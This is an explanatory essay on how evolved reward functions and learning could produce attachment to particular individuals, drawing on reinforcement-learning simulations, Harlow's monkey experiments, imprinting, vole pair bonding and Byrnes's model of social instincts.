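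An agent with a fitness-based reward could still learn that water is valuable, much as the mouse in the first section learned to value a sound. But it has to learn this by working backwards from the food, one step of the route at a time, whereas a penalty for thirst makes drinking rewarding immediately. The best reward function reflects a fact that holds in every environment, that thirst gets in the way of eating. It doesn't specify where the water is, so each agent learns that for itself. The defender divides the work between genes and learning in the same way when explaining the new father.

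Some of the differences between rewards had more to do with the learning method than with food or water. A reward that was positive when the agent wasn't hungry and zero otherwise did very poorly. Making the reward for hunger slightly negative helped, presumably because the agent's starting estimates, which were close to zero, were then optimistic. An agent with optimistic estimates keeps trying untested actions.

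Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, note that a simple reward for fitness would still be enough if agents could learn for long enough in an unchanging environment, by a method certain to find the best behaviour. They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who similarly concluded that a creature that fully understood how its world worked would do best by valuing only the number of its descendants. A creature without that understanding can gain from also valuing things like eating and sex. This helps to explain why people didn't evolve an overriding desire for grandchildren. Knowing what grandchildren are is of limited use to someone who can't tell which of today's choices will lead to them.

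### Rewards for play and exploration

Animals work for food and water, but they also put effort into things that don't seem to meet any need. Harry Harlow reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys would work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any outside reward. A second experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how a reward for this sort of behaviour could improve fitness.

The grid is the same, but it now contains two boxes. When the agent opens a closed box, it has one step to eat the food inside before the food escapes. In the harder version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first 10,000, so nothing it does in the first half of its life can add to its fitness.

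Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box had just opened and −0.05 the rest of the time, so opening a box raised the agent's reward slightly even when the box was empty. Agents with this function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they already knew how to reach and open the boxes, while agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

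Agents with the fitness-based reward ended up mostly staying near one box and waiting for it to close, while those with the best reward ran back and forth between the two boxes and ate from both.

The longer paper adds a foraging test, in which Singh and colleagues simulate a bird looking for a worm at the ends of three corridors. The bird can't see the worm until it gets there. After it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans using what it has learned about its surroundings, but its planning method ignores where it has recently been, so it keeps expecting food where it has found it before.

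The bird's reward combines eating with novelty. The novelty of an action is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. Repeating an action after one step scores 0, and after ten steps it scores 0.9. Singh and colleagues varied the weights on eating and novelty and counted the worms the bird ate in 10,000 steps.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten |
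|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (the bird moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that was rewarded only for worms did much worse than one moving at random, because it got stuck where it wrongly expected food. The novelty reward kept the best bird moving systematically from corridor to corridor. This reward function is fixed, but its outputs change, since the same move in the same place earns more or less reward depending on how recently the bird made it.

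Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp division between rewards for basic needs and rewards for things like play. Sex is more closely connected to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict it.

### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

Singh and colleagues found their best rewards by searching a long list of candidates. Their results show that an indirect reward can be useful, but not that natural selection would produce one.

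The idea of evolving rewards in a simulation goes back at least to Ackley and Littman's *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992). Singh and colleagues describe that work as directly evolving secondary rewards, which are signals that an animal normally learns to value, as the mouse did with the sound.

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, evolved primary rewards in a simulation where selection happens through births and deaths. The agents are discs that move around a flat space looking for food. They use energy to stay alive and more energy to move. Agents with plenty of energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die, though the risk of death also rises with age. A child inherits its parent's reward function with some random mutation, but nothing its parent learned, so it has to learn to forage from scratch.

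Two numbers in the reward function could evolve, the reward for each piece of food and the reward for physical effort, and both started close to zero. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the reward for food had evolved to be positive in almost all agents in all five runs.

Kanagawa and Doya expected agents to evolve a negative reward for effort, something like fatigue, because effort uses energy. The reward did become slightly negative in three runs, but it became strongly positive in the other two. They guess that a reward for moving encourages newborn agents to explore before they have found any food, even though it makes experienced agents inefficient.

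The environment affected which rewards evolved. When food was very dense, agents rarely evolved a large reward for food, probably because they could survive without one. When food moved to a different corner after every 1,000 pieces eaten, the reward for effort was mostly negative in all five runs.

Kanagawa and Doya then added a second kind of food. When it was low in energy, the evolved reward for it ranged from negative to positive. When it was poisonous, so that eating it drained energy, the reward was still positive in most runs. The agents still survived, helped by a larger reward for normal food. Selection in this simulation reliably produced the most important reward but had much less control over the others. Chance probably played a large part, because the basic setup supported only about 130 to 150 agents at a time.

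### When the surroundings change

A reward function that is optimal in one range of environments can be poor in another. The agents in the box experiment would have opened empty boxes all their lives if the food had never appeared.

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, describe organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An animal's inherited traits keep working in the way that helped its ancestors, whether or not this still helps the animal. A 2007 essay by Yudkowsky on this distinction uses the human taste for sugar and fat as its main example. These foods were scarce and valuable to our ancestors, and they taste just as good now that many people can afford to eat harmful amounts. According to the wiki, if taste buds maximized fitness, we might expect people who got too many calories and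 too few micronutrients to start finding lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

Contraception is a different kind of mismatch from sugar, which became too plentiful. People used their ability to plan to get the pleasure of sex without the pregnancies that used to follow. As Yudkowsky points out, the brain makes sex pleasurable whether or not it could produce a child. Contraception doesn't always reduce fitness, since it can help parents invest more in fewer children. But some people use it to avoid ever having children, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are trying to maximize fitness.

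These examples help the defender explain why people's values aren't simply about reproduction, but they don't yet explain how one person's values change. The liking for sugar stayed the same while the food supply changed. Explaining the father's case also requires an account of learning.

### Distinguishing an evolved reward from a by-product

Explanations of this kind are too easy to invent. For almost anything people enjoy, someone can think of a way it might have helped their ancestors reproduce. Critics call such explanations "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales about how animals got features such as the leopard's spots. Someone could explain the new father's devotion by saying that children with devoted fathers were more likely to survive, and his earlier boredom by saying that a man without children had better uses for his time. They could also have invented an explanation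 if he had stayed bored after his daughter was born.

This criticism applies to Yudkowsky's essay, which lists discovering important truths and arguing persuasively as evolved rewards but gives no evidence that they are innate. People might instead learn to enjoy winning arguments because it earns them respect.

The simulations don't remove the difficulty, because researchers chose the conditions. Singh and colleagues included novelty in the foraging test because they expected exploration to help, and they set the rate at which boxes closed so that running between them would be worthwhile. Kanagawa and Doya had to choose rates of energy use that their population could survive. Doubling the energy used for movement led to extinction in all ten of their test runs. The simulated agents also don't raise their young, so they provide no direct evidence about parental love. The simulations make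 the general argument for indirect rewards much more credible, but a claim about a particular human reward needs evidence from people and other animals.

Research on curiosity offers two ways to tell whether a reward is inborn. The first is to see how early it appears. According to Singh and colleagues, children begin exploring very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food or comfort. This test misses some inborn rewards, such as those of sexual attraction, which appear only years after birth. The second is to see whether the reward keeps its appeal without bringing food or comfort. A learned reward like the mouse's sound loses its value when the cheese stops coming, but animals remain motivated to explore. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and rats will even cross an electrified grid to reach one.

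An inborn reward can still be an accident or a side effect. Many of Kanagawa and Doya's agents were born with a positive reward for poison, and an observer who saw only those agents might have invented a hidden benefit to explain it. Comparing the runs makes this mistake less likely, because the reward for normal food was positive in every run, unlike the reward for poison.

For real animals, the closest substitute for repeated runs is a comparison between species. If sweetness is rewarding because it led our ancestors to sugar, animals descended from strict meat-eaters should get little reward from it. Cats fit this prediction, since they can't taste sugar.

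The strength of a reward can also suggest whether selection shaped it. In the Hungry-Thirsty experiment, agents did worse when the penalty for thirst was much larger or smaller than 0.04. If selection tuned a human reward in a similar way, people who feel it unusually strongly or weakly should have tended to leave fewer descendants under ancestral conditions. We would have no particular reason to expect this if the reward were a harmless by-product. This is hard to test, though, because hardly anyone now lives under those conditions, and modern conditions may have changed which strength is best.

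Even good evidence that selection shaped an attachment wouldn't show that it did so through reward. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that learning from reward can help other forms of learning to evolve. A reward signal carries very little information about what happened, so learning from it is slow. If a mutation lets other information influence learning too, and this helps, selection will keep the mutation. As such mutations accumulate, the species will depend less on reward. Reward would have helped the species discover which behaviours were worth learning, and later mutations would have made those behaviours quicker to learn.

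If parental attachment evolved in this way, evolution would explain it, but a fixed reward function might explain little of it. One test would be whether parents become attached at the usual speed when most of the usual rewards are missing, as they can be with a baby who hardly ever smiles or settles.

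## How could a fixed reward system produce love for one particular person?

No baby is born knowing which woman is its mother, yet within months it wants her rather than other women. In the first half of the twentieth century, most psychologists explained this by food. They thought a baby comes to love its mother by association, because she relieves inborn drives such as hunger and thirst. On this theory, babies value their mothers much as the mouse in the first section valued the sound that came before the cheese.

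In *The Nature of Love*, Harlow (1958) raised the difficulty that animals lose interest in a learned signal of food fairly quickly once the food stops coming, while people go on loving their mothers for decades after they stop depending on them for meals.

### Cloth mothers and wire mothers

Harlow, the psychologist whose monkeys worked on puzzles without any outside reward, had taken more than 60 newborn macaques from their mothers and raised them on bottles. The infants clung to the gauze pads on their cage floors and threw tantrums when staff removed the pads for cleaning. This made him suspect that touch mattered as well as milk, so he built two kinds of artificial mother to test this. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, with a light bulb behind it for warmth. The other was wire mesh, also heated, and could support and feed an infant just as well. Eight newborns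 each had both kinds attached to their cage. Four got their milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire one.

Both groups spent far more time on the cloth mother. Those that got their milk from the wire mother spent less time on it as they grew and more on the cloth one, which is the opposite of what an association with food should produce. The preference lasted throughout the 165 days of testing. The wire mother fed them adequately, since infants raised on it alone drank as much and gained as much weight as infants raised on a cloth mother alone.

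Tests with frightened infants are more informative than time spent on a soft object, which may show only that softness is pleasant. In *Love in Infant Monkeys*, Harlow (1959) describes confronting infants with a mechanical teddy bear that marched forward beating a drum. They overwhelmingly ran to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them. He also put four of them in a strange room for three minutes at a time. When the cloth mother was there, they clutched it, then began to explore and kept coming back to it. Without it, many froze or ran around screaming, and their distress scores were about twice as high. The wire mother didn't calm them, even if it had fed them.

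This is strong evidence against food as the main source of attachment. But a defender of a fixed reward function can account for it by adding contact to the list of innate rewards. If touching something soft and warm is rewarding from birth, an infant will learn to value whatever provides it. Harlow treated "contact comfort" as a basic motive, so he disputed which rewards are innate without rejecting the idea that attachments grow out of them.

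Harlow's evidence that the attachment lasts is a little weaker than it looks. He took the first four infants away from their artificial mothers at about five and a half months old and tested them for another six months. They kept unfastening latches to reach the cloth mother and opening a door to look at it, with little or no decline. But several of the tests let the monkeys hold the cloth mother again, so the reward never stopped entirely. Harlow himself concluded that the bond could survive on "relatively infrequent contact reinforcement". In the later tests he also covered the cloth mother with a clear plastic box. The monkeys were upset at first, but they had come to find the sight of the mother comforting, and they soon played around the box and stayed almost as calm as when they could touch the mother.

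Four other infants had no artificial mother at home until they were 250 days old. At first they screamed and kept away from the mothers, for between 12 and 48 hours. Within ten days, though, they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother and less than an hour and a half on the wire one. They spent only about half as long on the cloth mother as the first group had, perhaps because they had missed something early on or because they were older.

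None of this shows love for one particular mother, because Harlow didn't test whether a monkey could tell its own cloth mother from another. He came closest with a single infant that was born a month early, before anyone had made a face for its cloth mother, so the mother's head was a plain ball of wood. After 180 days the infant got two new cloth mothers with painted faces, and it turned both heads around to see only the blank side. It did this every time the experimenter turned them back, and later it began pulling the heads off. The infant must have learned this preference from its first mother, since monkeys can hardly have evolved a preference for mothers without faces.

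### Imprinting

Some birds form an attachment much faster. A gosling will follow a conspicuous object it sees during a short period after hatching, usually its mother but sometimes a boot or a box. Biologists call this filial imprinting.

Experiments on domestic chicks in the 1980s, by Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and others, separated two parts of imprinting. Chicks that had spent their first day in the dark, with nothing to imprint on, still tended to approach a stuffed hen rather than a box. A stuffed hen with its parts jumbled attracted them just as well, as long as the head and neck were intact. Damage to one region of the forebrain removed what chicks had learned about a particular object, but not their general preference for hens. Chicks apparently inherit both a rough detector for hens and a separate ability to learn what one object looks like.

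In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025), the physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sketches how two such parts could work together in goslings, whose critical period he puts at 13 to 16 hours after hatching. During those hours, whenever a crude visual system in the midbrain responds to something vaguely like a mother, the response trains a second circuit to recognize what the gosling is looking at. The training then stops permanently, and from then on the gosling gets a reward for being near whatever the second circuit recognizes. Byrnes offers this partly as an exercise and admits he hasn't read the imprinting literature deeply, but the experiments on chicks fit it fairly well.

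The reward here has the form R(s, m), where s is the situation and m is the memory of the object. R never changes, while m starts out blank and experience fills it in once. This is another case of state augmentation. A genome can produce an attachment to an individual without describing that individual, because it only has to specify when and how the memory forms. Since m can't change after that, the attachment doesn't depend on what the object does later, and a father whose love worked this way would love his baby just as much after a week of colic.

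Human attachment is more flexible. Children adopted well after infancy can become attached to their new parents, and even Harlow's monkeys could first form an attachment at 250 days old.

### Pair bonds in prairie voles

Prairie voles, small North American rodents, form lasting bonds with their mates as adults. *The Neurobiology of Love and Pair Bonding from Human and Animal Perspectives* describes the usual test for this bond. Researchers tether a vole's partner in one chamber and a stranger of the same sex as the partner in another, then let the vole move freely between these and a third, empty chamber. Bonded prairie voles spend more time with the partner, while meadow voles, which are not monogamous, spend little time with either. The test therefore measures attachment to an individual, unlike a choice between cloth and wire.

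For years, the hormone oxytocin seemed essential to the bond. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* reviews experiments in which females came to prefer a male partner after researchers infused oxytocin into their brains, but not if they also received a drug that blocks its effects. Then Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to produce three lines of voles with no working oxytocin receptor. After seven days housed with a normal partner of the opposite sex, males and females from all three lines huddled with their partners about as selectively as ordinary voles did. Most also attacked strangers, though in one line the males were not clearly more aggressive towards strangers than towards partners. Females without the receptor could even nurse, although their pups were underweight at weaning.

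The earlier drugs may have affected other receptors too, or voles that grow up without the receptor may develop another way to bond. Berendzen and colleagues checked for extra oxytocin and extra vasopressin, a related hormone, and found neither, but they couldn't rule out subtler kinds of compensation.

More recent work suggests that the receptor matters most at the start of a relationship. In *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026) recorded 37 voles' brain activity as they met a partner, mated and reunited after a separation. The recordings came from the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Females without the receptor investigated a new male less than ordinary females did, and their nucleus accumbens responded less when they sniffed his hindquarters. Males without it investigated new females more. By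 the reunion, four days after the first meeting, females without the receptor responded to their partners much as ordinary females did. Voles without the receptor also take longer to develop a preference for their partner. Oxytocin seems to affect how quickly voles bond, and how they treat new acquaintances, more than whether they can bond at all, which makes it harder to identify the inborn reward for love with a single "love hormone".

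Dopamine has a different role, which depends on the receptors it acts on. *Neural Processing of Facial Attractiveness and Romantic Love* summarizes a study of male voles in which activating D2-type receptors in part of the nucleus accumbens helped a bond form, while activating D1-type receptors prevented one. After two weeks with a female, but not after 24 hours, the males had more D1-type receptors there. Blocking these receptors stopped bonded males from attacking unfamiliar females. Forming one bond therefore seems to change the brain in a way that makes another less likely. The reward machinery is not quite fixed here, but the change follows a regular course and a modeller could include it in the state, as with the hormones of pregnancy.

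In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects the selective nature of pair bonds*, Pierce, Protter and colleagues (2024) trained female voles to press levers for brief access to their partner or to a stranger. The voles' brains released more dopamine when they pressed for the partner and the door opened than when they did the same for a stranger or worked for food. Yet they pressed about as often for the stranger as for the partner. A drug that blocks D1-type dopamine receptors made them press less for both and try less hard to climb a barrier to the partner, but didn't affect their preference for huddling with the partner. Dopamine seems to matter more for how hard a bonded vole works to reach company than for which companion it chooses once it gets there.

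The extra dopamine voles release for a partner also declined after a long separation. This looks more like a learned value fading without reward than like imprinting. But the measurements can't show whether a partner's company is more rewarding in itself or the vole has only learned to expect more from it, because dopamine release when the door opens would be higher in either case.

### Growing up with a sibling

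People can increase their genetic fitness by helping their siblings and by not having children with them, but nobody can see who shares their genes. In a 2007 study in *Nature*, Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides proposed that the brain estimates kinship from cues that were reliable for our ancestors. The better cue is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn. Younger siblings can't have seen this happen with older ones, so their brains should rely on how many years the two lived together while their parents were looking after them.

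The researchers asked people, among other things, what favours they had done for a sibling, whether they would donate a kidney to that sibling, and how disgusting they would find sex with them. According to UCSB, where Tooby and Cosmides worked, the study had more than 600 subjects. The cues predicted both greater altruism and greater sexual aversion. Later studies of altruism in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina supported both cues, but found that seeing one's *father* with a newborn made no difference.

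The evidence consists of correlations in what people report. Children who live together for longer also have more time to play together and to hear their parents tell them to share, so ordinary reward learning could explain the altruism. It has more trouble explaining the aversion, because if years of pleasant company simply raised a person's learned value, a much-loved sibling should be at least as attractive as a stranger.

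It seems more likely that the brain keeps a separate estimate of kinship for each familiar person, and that a higher estimate makes us more generous toward that person and less sexually interested in them. If so, the innate reward system can treat individuals differently without containing a description of any of them. It would also mean that one number for how much we value someone isn't enough to describe how the system treats them.

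### Why genes can't point to a friend

Suppose Maya has a friend called Anna. Maya's genes don't describe Anna. Even if they contained a perfect description of friendship, it would be useless unless something connected it to the neurons that represent friends in Maya's brain. Maya learned her concepts of friendship and of Anna, and nobody could have predicted which neurons would end up representing them.

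Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, compares the genome's problem to that of an engineer who wants an AI system to value trees. Before training, the engineer can't write a program that reads off how many trees the system believes there are, because the engineer doesn't know where or how the network will encode the concept of a tree. Turner infers that the genome likewise can't specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about their family, or about death, and then produces reward or fear. It can specify circuits that respond to signals from the senses, such as an inborn detector for cute faces wired to cells in the eye, because these signals arrive at predictable places.

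Perhaps each important concept ends up in roughly the same place in everyone's brain, where an inborn circuit could find it. Turner replies that people born blind have brain functions laid out very differently and still care about other people. He initially put the probability that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about people at less than 4 percent. After a conversation, he put the probability that genes have access to several interesting mental events at about 8 percent, and later lowered it to 3 percent.

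These odds look too low, unless "access" means only direct access. An inborn circuit could contain a rough template and strengthen its connections to whichever neurons respond most when something fits the template. Imprinting works somewhat like this. A commenter on Turner's essay calls this "proxy matching", in which a simple inborn circuit picks out roughly the right learned circuit at a critical stage, and the learned circuit gradually takes over. Another commenter notes that animals had systems for regulating the body long before they had a cortex. Evolution could have tied kinds of learning that evolved later to these older systems' signals, producing something like hunger or love without locating any concept. Turner could accept much of this, since his main conclusion is that fairly simple inborn circuits produce our complicated values indirectly.

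*The heritability of human values* criticizes this view using behaviour genetics, which finds that genetic differences partly explain why people's values differ. But genes can influence values without encoding them. A gene that made someone slightly more sensitive to crying, for example, could make them more likely to give to a children's charity. A comment on the essay roughly estimates how much genes would have to encode. Humans have about 25,000 genes and 100 trillion connections between neurons. The inborn reward circuits might take thousands of lines of code to describe, but everything an adult likes and wants might take millions or billions.

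### How a thought of Anna could trigger an inborn reaction

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024) gives a detailed proposal for indirect access. He divides the brain into two parts. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, includes the innate reward function and follows rules that the genes specify. The "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts more or less random and learns throughout life. Maya's knowledge of Anna is all in the learning subsystem, but her innate rewards come from the steering subsystem, which has no concept of Anna.

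The steering subsystem has some crude senses of its own. A visual area in the midbrain can respond to a simple pattern like a face or a scuttling spider, and other areas respond to the sound of a voice. Byrnes proposes that all the inborn detectors for other people turn on one shared signal, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. (A conspecific is a member of the same species.)

Circuits that Byrnes calls "thought assessors" connect the two subsystems. Each receives activity from the learning subsystem and learns to predict one inborn reaction, such as getting goosebumps or flinching. It learns from its prediction errors, as in the first section, but it predicts that reaction instead of the total reward to come.

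For example, suppose Maya sometimes meets Anna in a café and sometimes goes there alone. She has an inborn feeling of comfort, with a strength of 1 when Anna is there and 0 when she isn't. An assessor predicts this feeling by adding up the weights of the things Maya notices. After each visit, the weight of each thing she noticed changes by half the prediction error.

| Visit | What Maya notices | Comfort predicted | Comfort felt | Weight for Anna after | Weight for café after |
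|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna and café | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Café | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Anna and café | 0.75 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Café | 0.38 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 5 | Anna and café | 0.81 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 6 | Café | 0.28 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.14 |

If the visits continue like this, Anna's weight will approach 1 and the café's will approach 0. Maya's genes supplied the feeling and the learning rule. The neurons that represent Anna gained influence because their activity predicted the feeling, so nothing had to locate them in advance.

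A thought assessor can also set off the reaction it predicts. Byrnes uses this to explain why people get nervous when they hear there is a spider behind them, before they have seen it. In the same way, Maya, sitting on a train, can feel some of the comfort of Anna's company when she thinks about her.

The assessors have to learn about the right things. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about a holiday, it would be unhelpful for them to become afraid of holidays. Byrnes suggests that an inborn reflex first forces the person's attention onto the spider, and that the assessors learn only while the person is paying attention to what they see.

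Byrnes uses a similar idea to explain how the steering subsystem could respond to another person's feelings. Maya has an assessor for pleasure, which has learned from her own experience to associate the concept of pleasure with the feeling. She has also learned that smiling goes with pleasure, so seeing Anna smile activates the concept. He proposes that when the flag for other people comes on, Maya's brain stops attending to her own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. Any pleasure the assessor signals in that moment is probably Anna's. The assessor also stops learning at such moments. Otherwise it would learn that Anna's smiles don't reliably come with pleasure for Maya, and would stop responding to them.

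### The history of one friendship

Two further quantities determine what Maya's brain does with this information. One represents how far she regards the other person as a friend (positive) or an enemy (negative). The other is her level of arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes gives no formula, but the simplest version would be

reward = friendship × arousal × the other person's apparent pleasure

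where displeasure counts as negative. If Maya's friendship with Anna is 0.5, her arousal is 1, and Anna's apparent pleasure is −0.8 because she has just lost her job, the reward is −0.4, so the news is unpleasant for Maya. If Anna were an enemy, at −0.5, the same news would give Maya a reward of 0.4. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes calls the reward that comes from the feelings of friends "sympathy reward".

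When Anna first joins Maya's office, her face and voice turn on Maya's flag for other people, but the friendship value is about zero, and Maya hardly minds that Anna has a headache. Over the next few months, Anna makes Maya laugh, shares her lunch and covers for Maya when she is late, all of which are pleasant in ordinary ways. Byrnes suggests that the friendship value rises when good feelings keep coinciding with thoughts of someone, and that thought assessors store this value, so that soon just thinking of Anna brings it back.

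From then on, Maya gets rewards that depend on how Anna seems to feel. She finds Anna's misery unpleasant and Anna's relief pleasant, so she learns what cheers Anna up. She also comes to want Anna to be well as an end in itself. Byrnes calls this a desire, meaning a learned concept that has become motivating because it was active just before a reward. He thinks the same circuit makes Maya want Anna to like her. Years later, when Anna is living abroad and writes that she is ill, the letter alone upsets Maya.

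The friendship begins much like the mouse's interest in the sound, because Maya associates Anna with lunch and laughter. But once Maya's rewards depend on how Anna seems to be doing, Maya can keep caring about her even if Anna no longer provides lunch. If the proposal is right, rewards that evolved because they helped people pass on their genes could lead someone to care about a friend who can do nothing for them. And since every inborn part of the process is general, the proposal also explains how someone can come to care about a particular person whom the genome doesn't describe.

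### Evidence for the proposal

The proposal requires the brain to produce innate rewards in response to things it has learned. Songbirds may provide the best evidence that this can happen. As the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains in Asterisk, a young bird memorizes a tutor's song and then practises thousands of times, comparing its own notes with the memory. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note is closer to the tutor's song or further from it. The bird's genes can't have specified that particular song, so the reward signal must depend on something the bird learned from one individual. The signal also depends on the situation, and becomes much weaker when the bird sings to a potential mate.

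The link to the tutor is partly an inference. In the best-known experiment, published by Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues in 2016, zebra finches sometimes heard a distorted version of one syllable as they sang it. Certain dopamine neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more when an expected distortion didn't occur. This is good evidence that the neurons respond to errors in the song. But distortion makes a syllable less like both the tutor's version and the bird's own usual version, so the experiment doesn't show which one the brain uses for comparison.

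Marblestone also mentions more general evidence for the division between steering and learning. Circuits in the hypothalamus of mice make isolation unpleasant and motivate the animals to seek company. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, much as one would expect if the brain trained many assessors separately. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes locates most of the inborn rules. The survey is rather weak support, since these regions also regulate functions like sleep and body temperature, which might require many cell types.

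None of these findings tests the specific circuit for sympathy. Byrnes cites an experiment in which rats freed other rats from restraints only if they felt friendly towards them, as the friendship value would predict. But he concedes that rats might simply find the happy squeaks of other rats rewarding, which wouldn't require them to represent anyone's feelings.

Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details". Byrnes regards the two subsystems and the thought assessors as "rock-solid", but he is less sure about how the brain reads other people's feelings, and he describes the specific social circuits he proposes as speculative and "oversimplified at best". He can only guess where in the hypothalamus the flag for other people might be, but he suggests looking for it by finding the cells that detect faces and tracing where their signals go. He still calls the account a sketch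 in the title of a May 2026 version. Even the division into two subsystems depends on the assumption that the cortex learns its concepts more or less from scratch, and other scientists think much more of its organization is inborn.

### Love that is unpleasant, and love that accepts no substitute

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes says that love probably depends on a separate circuit from sympathy, which he doesn't describe. This gap is serious because if Anna's suffering is unpleasant for Maya, the easiest remedy is to stop thinking about Anna. Byrnes recognizes the problem and asks why anyone pays attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that people like to think of themselves as compassionate, that anxiety holds their attention whether they like it or not, and that other drives play a part, including love, which he leaves unexplained.

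The friendship value may make things worse. Byrnes tentatively suggests that feeling bad while thinking of someone could push it towards "enemy". If so, a friend who was depressed for years would come to seem like an enemy simply because thinking about her was painful. Some friendships do end roughly this way, but parents don't usually turn against a chronically ill child. Byrnes expects the friendship value to have many other inputs, and in the parents' case one of them would have to outweigh years of worry and lost sleep.

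Sympathy reward also responds to how someone seems to feel, which isn't always what matters to the people who love them. Byrnes observes that it gives us some motive to slip an unhappy friend a happiness drug against her wishes, but most people who loved her would be horrified to do so. He attributes their horror mainly to our desire for approval, but they surely care about her wishes too.

It is also unclear why love lasts. Byrnes holds that the brain will "promptly" unlearn a desire that stops predicting reward, yet a widow may love her husband ten years after his death. If thinking about him triggers the warm feeling that her thought assessors predict, there is no error to correct, so her love might sustain itself. But the same reasoning implies that a fear of spiders could never fade, and such fears do fade when people spend time near harmless spiders. Occasional reminders might keep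 her love going instead, as occasional contact may have done for Harlow's monkeys. Or perhaps the brain stops updating some attachments after a time, as in imprinting.

These possibilities have different implications for whether someone else could replace the person we love. Byrnes's account explains why Maya would rather see Anna than a stranger, because her assessors have learned about Anna. It can also explain why Anna's identical twin wouldn't be a substitute. Maya thinks of Anna as one individual with a history, and once Maya knows she is talking to the twin, she is no longer thinking about Anna.

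But suppose Maya could be sure that if she gave up Anna, she would become just as close within a year to Beth, who is a little more cheerful. Say that friendship with Anna provides a reward of 1 a day, and that Beth would provide nothing in the first year and 1.1 a day after that. If Maya doesn't discount the future, she will break even after eleven years and be better off from then on. An agent that cared only about its total reward would accept the exchange. Most people would find the offer distasteful if it involved a close friend and appalling if it involved a child. Maya might also refuse it, because she decides by what she cares about now, which is Anna, and not by the rewards she can expect later.

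The exchange wouldn't even bring an imprinted gosling more reward, because nothing new could ever match its memory. A vole's bond, however, weakens after a long separation. People differ from both. A widower can fall in love again and still love his first wife, and parents don't usually love their first child less after having a second. A fixed reward system could produce this pattern if it formed a new lasting memory for each person who became close enough. Nobody has found such a memory in the human brain, though the research on siblings may hint at one, since the number of years two people lived together as children predicts how they treat each other as adults.

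## Do learners come to value reward itself, or the things that brought it?

Suppose a doctor offers the new father a drug that would give his brain every reward his daughter gives it, at the same strength, for the rest of his life, but only if he never sees her again. He would also save money and sleep through the night. If he wants reward itself, he should accept, but most fathers would find the offer appalling.

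In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick described a more general version, a machine that gives people whatever experiences they like. In surveys since then, most people have said they would refuse to plug in for life, seemingly in part because they are attached to the lives they already have. Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?*, asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. Only about half wanted to leave, even when their real life was that of a multimillionaire artist. The refusals may therefore be weak evidence of how much people value reality. They still count against the idea that people simply want as much reward as possible, because in both cases many chose the life they were attached to over the prospect of a more pleasant one.

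Love can also continue after its rewards stop, as it does for the widow in the last section. This is a separate problem, because a value could last for decades and still be replaced by the desire for a drug that was rewarding enough.

### Why a value might outlast its reward

On the simplest theory, a learned value is just a prediction of reward. The update rule in the first section then implies that love should fade about as quickly as it grew. Each time an expected reward fails to come, the value loses a fraction α of its size, so after n disappointments a value V₀ has shrunk to

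V₀(1 − α)ⁿ

The value closes the same fraction of the remaining gap each time, whether it is growing or shrinking, so losing half its strength takes as many occasions as getting halfway to full strength did. If six months of daily contact brought the father halfway to loving his daughter, six unrewarding months should take away half of his love, yet some parents of teenagers go through longer unrewarding stretches without losing that much.

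A defender can reply that unlearning is sometimes slower than learning. Since the 1930s, psychologists have found that animals keep doing something for longer after the rewards stop if it was rewarded only occasionally. This makes sense if the animal is trying to work out whether its circumstances have changed. A single failure is informative if food used to come every time, but if it came one time in ten, a run of 20 failures has a 12 percent chance of happening even when nothing has changed (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). This doesn't explain why the widow still loves her husband, because she already knows he won't come back.

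The psychologist Gordon Allport thought cases like this needed a different explanation. In 1937 he proposed that a motive can become independent of whatever first produced it, which he called functional autonomy. One of his examples is a mother who didn't want her child. At first she looks after him only because she fears the law and the neighbours, or hopes for support in her old age. Years later, none of those reasons is left. The child has become a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours criticize her for indulging him, but she sticks by him.

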